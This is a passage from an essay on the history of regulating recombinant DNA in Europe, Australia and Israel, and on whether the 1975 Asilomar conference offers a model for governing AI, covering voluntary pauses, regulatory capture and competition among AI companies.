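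The OECD was less sure about farms and the wider environment. It considered general international guidelines for such uses "premature" and advised step-by-step assessment during research and development. The experts had drawn most of their safety advice from experience with micro-organisms, and crops raise other questions, such as where pollen travels. The finding therefore counted against a law aimed at the technique, but did not mean every organism could be released without review.

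The European Community adopted such a law four years later, in the form of two directives passed on 23 April 1990. According to biosafety.be's *Biosafety worldwide*, a Belgian history of the rules, the member states were going against a general trend in industrialised countries towards self-assessment. The European Commission's environment directorate spent two years on the drafts, which the Commission presented in May 1988. Directive 90/219 covered the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, and Directive 90/220 covered the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. Directive 90/220 defined a modified organism as one with genetic changes that do not arise through mating or the natural reshuffling of DNA, and its annexes listed the techniques that counted as genetic modification.

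Suppose two laboratories disable the same gene in a soil bacterium and produce strains that behave identically. One uses radiation to cause random mutations and selects the right mutant, while the other uses recombinant DNA. Both strains deserve the same scrutiny under the OECD's reasoning. But the annexes to Directive 90/220 exempted mutation by radiation, so only the second laboratory needed official consent to release its strain, and it could wait up to 90 days for an answer.

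The biologists had made this distinction themselves. The Asilomar rules, the NIH guidelines and the work of EMBO's committee all singled out recombinant DNA. In 1982 the Community, still without binding law, recommended that member states set up systems for notifying the authorities of such work. By 1988 EMBO wanted product-based rules, but scientists had spent more than a decade treating the technique as the thing to regulate, and in this sense had prepared the way for the directives they opposed.

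The same rules had helped to delay legislation. While the research stayed in laboratories, governments could leave it to expert committees, and EMBO's committee opposed special laws in West Germany and Denmark. Its arguments carried less weight once companies and researchers wanted to release organisms outdoors. Denmark passed a strict law in 1986 and West Germany passed one in May 1990. In the United States, policymakers rejected laws aimed at the process of genetic engineering from the 1980s onwards, as Jasanoff (2005) recalls in *In the democracies of DNA*. All three countries first had guidelines written by scientists, but only the two European ones went on to pass special laws, so national politics must have decided much of the outcome.

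### Advice that arrived late

Many scientists thought the lawmakers had ignored them. Walter Doerfler, a virologist in the German delegation to the European Molecular Biology Conference, complained that "advice from scientists against legislation was ignored". Werner Franke, a cell biologist, resigned as the Conference's secretary general in November 1989, angry that the research ministry had not passed EMBO's statement on regulation to the relevant parliamentary committees. He compared the treatment of molecular biologists in Germany to the Galileo affair and to the Lysenko controversy, in which the Soviet state suppressed genetics. The German delegation apologised and blamed an office mistake, and Franke withdrew his resignation.

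Cassata and de Chadarevian's chronology weakens the complaint. EMBO's council issued its statement in October 1988, five months after the Commission presented its drafts. EMBO did not send it to members of the European Parliament until May 1989, when it invited them to consult its recombinant DNA committee, which it had "moth-balled" in 1980. The Conference had meanwhile decided that it could not comment on legislation because its delegates represented governments. Franke himself admitted that the scientific community had "acted too late". Better timing might not have been enough, however, since multinational companies also lobbied hard against process-based rules without success.

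The stronger reply to the scientists is that a legislature may have to consider more than laboratory safety. The OECD's experts could assess whether recombinant DNA created a special hazard, but a parliament may also have to decide who pays if an engineered crop cross-pollinates a neighbour's field, whether shoppers can avoid its products, and how far farmers should depend on a few seed companies. Evidence of safety helps with these decisions but does not settle them. Tooze had accepted part of this argument in 1976, when he called it "open to debate" whether technical experts should draw up policy at all.

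But this reply does not fully justify the directives. They set up a system of safety assessment, so it is fair to judge them partly by whether the technique was dangerous. Van den Daele and Broer (2021) write in *Rückblick auf die Grüne Gentechnik in Europa* that the official purpose of the directive that replaced 90/220 in 2001 is precaution, but that extensive safety research has not confirmed the fears behind it. They add that restrictive regulation and hostile public opinion have stifled engineered crops in Europe. If lawmakers mainly want to protect farmers' independence or consumers' choice, a safety permit is a poor tool, because it gives applicants no way to address those concerns.

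*Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* describes later European policy as a synthesis of two positions. Opponents of modified organisms had linked the organisms' novelty to demands for openness and public participation, while supporters, helped by world trade rules, had argued that science could establish the risks. Hindmarsh, citing Abels on the European struggle, describes a "Brussels" style of regulation that seeks legitimacy from public participation as well as from science. But the public still had only a small formal role in approving individual crops, so the new style changed how decisions were justified more than who made them.

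### Australia's long experiment with self-regulation

Australia kept closer to the Asilomar model. In *Edging Towards BioUtopia*, his fullest account of the country, Hindmarsh argues that Asilomar's organisers wanted above all to keep outside regulators away, and that the conference's real legacy was in-house oversight by scientists.

The Australian Academy of Science set up its own committee on recombinant DNA in 1975. In 1977–78 a University of Melbourne inquiry found serious failings in the regulation, and the biologists answered with their own report. The committee then moved into the federal Department of Science, which gave it official standing. When the environment department later tried to take it over, the industry minister arranged its transfer to the Department of Administrative Services to keep it out of "greenies hands". Laboratory biologists remained in control throughout, and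 the committee never had significant lay membership.

The makeup of the committee became a practical problem in the mid-1980s, when researchers began to plan releases. Its members admitted that they lacked the expertise to judge ecological effects, yet ecologists had little part in the decisions. This is the strongest part of Hindmarsh's case because it does not depend on anyone's motives, and even someone who wanted experts to make every decision would have wanted ecologists on the committee.

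Hindmarsh's claims about motives are harder to establish. He used a freedom of information request to obtain papers from the early 1990s in which officials and their allies called trust in regulation "the most effective single factor in gaining public acceptance of gene technology". The papers show that people promoting the technology valued regulation partly as a way to win over the public, but not what the academy's scientists wanted in 1975. A government can also pursue public trust by regulating well.

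Australia's voluntary system lost credibility in 1989, when newspapers in Adelaide reported an "uproar over mutant meat" after a breach of the guidelines. A parliamentary inquiry recommended mandatory national rules, but Parliament did not pass the Gene Technology Act until 2000, a quarter of a century after the academy formed its committee. Self-regulation delayed a special law, but its failure to control researchers also became an argument for one.

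Reynolds, in *Detoxification, Displacement and Deferral*, adds that the last voluntary committee earned praise for its standards and criticism for its weak monitoring. At first both supporters and opponents of genetic modification backed the Act, but they understood "risk assessment" differently. Opponents seem to have expected the new regulator to weigh the crops' risks against their benefits and conclude that the risks were greater, while supporters expected a scientific test that the crops would pass. The states kept the power to halt crops on marketing grounds, and every state that grew canola imposed a moratorium after the regulator approved engineered varieties.

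Reynolds praises Hindmarsh's history but notes that it does not specifically examine the state's part in these decisions. She points out that the Act gave the regulator a broad mandate and that the government's explanatory memorandum mentioned ethical and social concerns, but she argues that the regulator interpreted its job narrowly and left those concerns unresolved. Her account suggests that legislation may not open up the debate as some critics expect, since a statutory regulator can keep to a technical agenda much as a committee of scientists can.

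### Israel's quiet acceptance

Israel had few such disputes. Prainsack and Firestine, who wrote about the country for the special issue, offered an explanation in a related article, *Science for survival* (2006). They describe a small country that became a global player in biotechnology through government initiatives and permissive regulation. They attribute the lack of public controversy to cultural, religious and political narratives that present biotechnology as crucial to the continuity of Jewish existence in the region.

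Israeli biologists belonged to the same networks as their European colleagues. Cassata and de Chadarevian note that Israel joined the European Molecular Biology Conference because it had helped found EMBO, and an Israeli adviser strongly supported the containment hut in Heidelberg. West German biologists had access to the same advice, yet their country passed a strict law after a heated public debate. Shared scientific guidance therefore cannot explain the difference between the two countries, and the cultural explanation that Prainsack and Firestine offer remains possible. The effect of culture is difficult to isolate, however, because a government that promotes an industry and regulates it lightly also gives potential opponents fewer occasions to object.

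## Asilomar as a model for AI self-governance

The articles in the special issue deal with biotechnology, and later readers have applied their arguments to artificial intelligence. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) list Gottweis's article and Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* among the works that criticise the 1975 conference for limiting itself to technical experts and technical questions. Blue and Hogan make the same criticism of the AI principles that researchers and executives wrote at Asilomar in 2017.

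Supporters of the precedent point out that the biologists paused and agreed on precautions although they had no proof of harm and no law required them to act. Chehadé (2024), in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, wants scientists to play the same role for AI. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* adds that oversight and innovation are compatible, since universities built safer laboratories and the NIH formed its advisory committee while the research continued. In 2026 the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft titled a slide *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI* and compared AI to recombinant DNA in bacteria, as something "too dangerous to let loose".

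Other people who want to slow AI do not rely on Asilomar. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They did not mention the biologists. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took nuclear diplomacy as a precedent, according to Quartz (2026). The 2026 proposals resemble the biologists' rules in places, but the companies did not necessarily copy them.

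### The 2017 principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought more than a hundred people to Asilomar to discuss beneficial AI. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed existing reports into a list of principles and revised it after surveying the participants. At the conference, small groups proposed changes and sometimes competing versions. A final survey of all participants produced 23 principles, each with at least 90 per cent support. The participants therefore had more time with the wording than the biologists of 1975, who voted on a text they had first read that morning.

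The institute's account does not mention the 1975 conference. GeekWire noted the shared location at the time, and Harvard International Review later called it "no coincidence".

The 1975 statement specified what kind of laboratory and host an experiment with mouse DNA required, whereas the 2017 principles are general aims. The principle on race avoidance, discussed in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), is that teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, but it includes no safety standard or penalty. The broad wording also allowed people to sign without agreeing on priorities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, supported a principle against assuming upper limits on future AI, but worried that it would distract people from job losses and terrorism.

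Blue and Hogan point out that the order of events also differed. The biologists paused and then met to write rules, whereas the institute published its principles first and called for a pause six years later. Its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, by a journalist who had covered the 1975 conference, compared this letter with the Berg letter. But Berg and his co-signatories offered to defer their own experiments, while the institute asked other organisations to stop, and the leading developers carried on.

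Organisers still use the Asilomar name. In April 2026 more than a hundred experts met at the same centre to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference secretariat adopted the principles based on the experts' discussions. This makes the document weaker evidence of agreement among the participants than the 2017 survey.

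### Grace's case study

The most detailed comparison is Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). Grace worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, and wanted to know whether preparing for those risks was unrealistically ambitious. She chose six features that might make such preparation look unpromising and checked whether the biologists had faced them too.

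| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI safety work in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | New organisms, though mutants and introduced species offered parallels | Greater, with possibilities such as government by non-humans |
| Support from scientists | Many leading figures, against some opposition | More mixed, with AI researchers rarely in the lead |
| Difficulty of prediction | High, with speculative arguments across several disciplines | Similar |
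| Value of the precautions if the danger proved unreal | Low, apart from better laboratory safety | Varied |
| Chance to learn from mistakes | Poor, because nobody could easily recall an escaped organism | Also poor |
| Time until the danger | Very short, since the experiments were already possible | Often fifteen years or more |

AI has moved closer to the 1975 case in scientific support and timing since Grace compared the two, which strengthens the analogy. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include senior scientists at the companies concerned. They warn that AI research may soon be automated, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.

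Grace has reservations about how much the conference achieved. It didn't avert a disaster, because recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, and she is unsure how well the precautions would have worked against a serious danger. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. In one of her examples, organisms escape about once a month and precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. This halves the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but only delays the disaster by about a month if it destroys civilisation.

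This matters for AI because people who cite Asilomar often fear a catastrophe. Precautions that make small accidents rarer may be well worth taking but still inadequate against a single irreversible one. Grace also doubts that the biologists would have halted a large part of their field if the danger had looked greater but remained unproven. Many of them wanted to continue their experiments and keep outside regulators away, and a significant minority thought science should never be constrained.

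### The argument over gene editing

In 2015 a similar argument arose over CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. Berg and Baltimore were among the biologists who proposed a worldwide moratorium on genetic changes that people would pass on to their descendants, and the American academies of science and medicine announced an international summit. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha replied in "CRISPR Democracy", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that Asilomar was a poor model. They call the version scientists like to cite "Asilomar-in-memory", a myth about a meeting that changed the world.

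Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha mainly object that the scientists narrowed the discussion to the risks they knew best, so other people had to defer to them. The conference left out the deliberate release of organisms because the participants felt unable to assess it reliably. When engineered crops arrived, farmers, consumers and foreign governments raised the missing questions through boycotts, lawsuits and import restrictions. They also deny that the conference won public trust. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy "in private", and the NIH added a few public representatives to its advisory committee only under the threat of legislation.

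In his article for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut goes further, arguing that self-regulation eventually "engendered reactive distrust", though he accepts that it may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a time.

It is hard to show that self-regulation caused the distrust, since Israel had similar scientific guidance but little public controversy. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha themselves note that medical biotechnology became more accepted than agricultural biotechnology, though both followed from the same conference. The argument is stronger if it claims only that the excluded questions did not go away, and that assurances about safety could not answer questions about ownership or consumer choice.

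### Who defines the risk

Many of the people who ranked the hazards in 1975 wanted to do the experiments. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own work was safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Pollack, whose phone call to Berg had started the discussion, described a "shade" that comes over one's eyes. He admitted that he would probably have explained away his own concern if his research had been at stake.

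AI developers have the same conflict of interest, but far more money is involved and outsiders can check less of their work. Cohen and Boyer published their method, which let other scientists judge what it could do. OpenAI gave no details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety, as Quartz noted in an article on what AI developers could learn from the 1975 Asilomar conference.

This conflict would affect any rule that let a company build its next system only after showing that its safeguards worked. OpenAI's leaders say AI companies should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report. Someone would then have to decide what counts as proof and how to measure whether one system is smarter than another. The biologists had similar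 arguments over how to rank their experiments. But a badly chosen measure of AI could also give one company an advantage over another, which is a good reason to have someone outside the industry choose it.

Blue and Hogan object instead that the 2017 AI conference dwelt on speculative threats to future generations and neglected present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The biologists had concentrated on immediate hazards and set distant ones aside. Blue and Hogan also name prominent critics of the industry who were absent from the 2017 conference, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender.

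The criticism of the narrow guest list is right, but the criticism of the topics is less convincing, since the 23 principles also covered privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. The danger of losing control of AI is also less remote than it seemed in 2017, now that the developers' own employees are warning about it. The comparison suggests that an expert panel may neglect distant dangers because they are hard to assess, or current harms because they seem minor beside a catastrophe.

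Defenders of Asilomar can answer that it was never meant to settle everything. Berg and Baltimore told Grace that its success depended on keeping to scientific issues, and that the format would not suit a moral dispute like the one over stem cells. On this view, AI specialists would work out how to test whether a model can evade its operators' control, while elected bodies would decide who should pay for the harm it causes. This division of labour is sensible provided someone takes up the questions the specialists leave aside, but in 1975 nobody at the conference had the job of passing them on.

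Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha prefer a process, taken from a 1996 US National Research Council report, in which the public helps set the initial questions and everyone returns to them as experience accumulates. An AI review that began with cyberattacks might later have to add job losses, even if the original safety tests were still sound. Inviting a wider range of guests to one meeting would not achieve this. The 2025 anniversary meeting, which discussed AI and biotechnology, included people from the social sciences, the arts and campaign groups. But Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of genetic engineering, described it as a closed event for 300 selected participants.

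### What gives voluntary rules force

Nobody had the means to enforce the 1974 moratorium, yet Grace finds that all scientists observed it, including those who disliked it. Baltimore told her that companies later followed every recommendation of the NIH's advisory committee, although the guidelines did not bind them. She adds that companies had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety than universities had, and that they followed the rules more rigorously than most academic organisations.

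Baltimore's memory, forty years later, is not conclusive evidence that companies behaved better, and companies near Boston also had local ordinances to obey and lenders to reassure. But the claim is at least plausible, because the insulin researchers who broke the guidelines in 1977 worked at a university. The scientists at Asilomar also had strong reasons to cooperate, including the fear of legislation and lawsuits and the need to keep their grants.

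No research agency has this hold over the leading AI companies, which raise their money mainly from investors and customers. The companies can also easily withdraw their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In June, Quartz reported, it argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads the field. It said a credible slowdown would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be difficult because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

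Breaches of a moratorium were probably easier to detect in 1974 than they would be in AI today. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the result, and publication would have exposed the breach. An AI company could train a model in secret and use it to help build the next one, gaining an advantage before outsiders knew the model existed.

The best reply to these difficulties is that a voluntary agreement can acquire legal or financial force later. The NIH adopted the conference's provisional statement the day after the meeting closed. AI companies' safety practices have begun to follow a similar path. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. These duties make it harder for a company to abandon its safety plans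 unnoticed, but they fall far short of an enforceable pause.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI reports that he also wants mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Many of the biologists at Asilomar hoped that their own rules would keep legislators away, so Amodei departs from their approach on this point.

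David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that powerful companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge resembles the European suspicion of an American "closed shop" after the Berg letter. The suspicion is reasonable in both cases, because established developers can usually afford compliance better than newcomers, but a rule may still be needed. The suspicion can be tested by checking whether an independent body sets the thresholds and whether those thresholds also restrain the large companies.

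### Restraint and commercial competition

The biologists gave up relatively little under the moratorium. It covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, during which they could do other work. The field was small, and university scientists dominated it. Even so, rivalry between Europe and the United States helped to loosen the rules within a few years.

A pause would stop work that is central to an AI company's business. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting problem. If two companies think a slowdown would be safer but only one stops, its rival takes the lead. If neither stops, both keep their position but face the greater danger. Each has a reason to continue whatever the other does, though both might prefer a joint pause. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026), Nick Fountain of NPR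 applied the same reasoning when he asked whether AI leaders could follow the gene scientists.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September 2026. Such agreement among rivals was striking, but endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. Huamani and Chan (2026) listed the obstacles in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, including competition with China, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so that year.

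Some of the people behind Asilomar later doubted that its approach suited a commercial field. In 2000 Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had addressed the biologists, arranged a meeting on whether the approach still applied, and many of the original organisers came. According to Blue and Hogan, the participants agreed that it was no longer appropriate. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised, the dispute over engineered food had shown the limits of safety assurances, and commercial interests had created conflicts. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, likewise thinks that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today, because competition and commercial pressure are greater.

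Defenders can point to companies that accepted strict rules willingly. Biogen chose Cambridge partly because the city had already settled what it would allow. A common rule can likewise free a cautious AI company from the fear of being overtaken by a less careful rival. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, suggested judging AI the way people judge airlines, by how reliably they avoid crashes. If customers and insurers did so, safety would become a commercial advantage. Cambridge could inspect a laboratory within its borders, but an AI company might still lose its lead to a developer in a country outside the agreement.

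Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public as early as possible. Once corporate scientists dominate a field, he wrote in a passage that Blue and Hogan quote, "it will simply be too late". Corporate scientists already dominate the development of the most advanced AI, so by Berg's standard it is too late for an Asilomar led by university researchers. His warning does not rule out government regulation, which can bind companies that would not restrain themselves alone.
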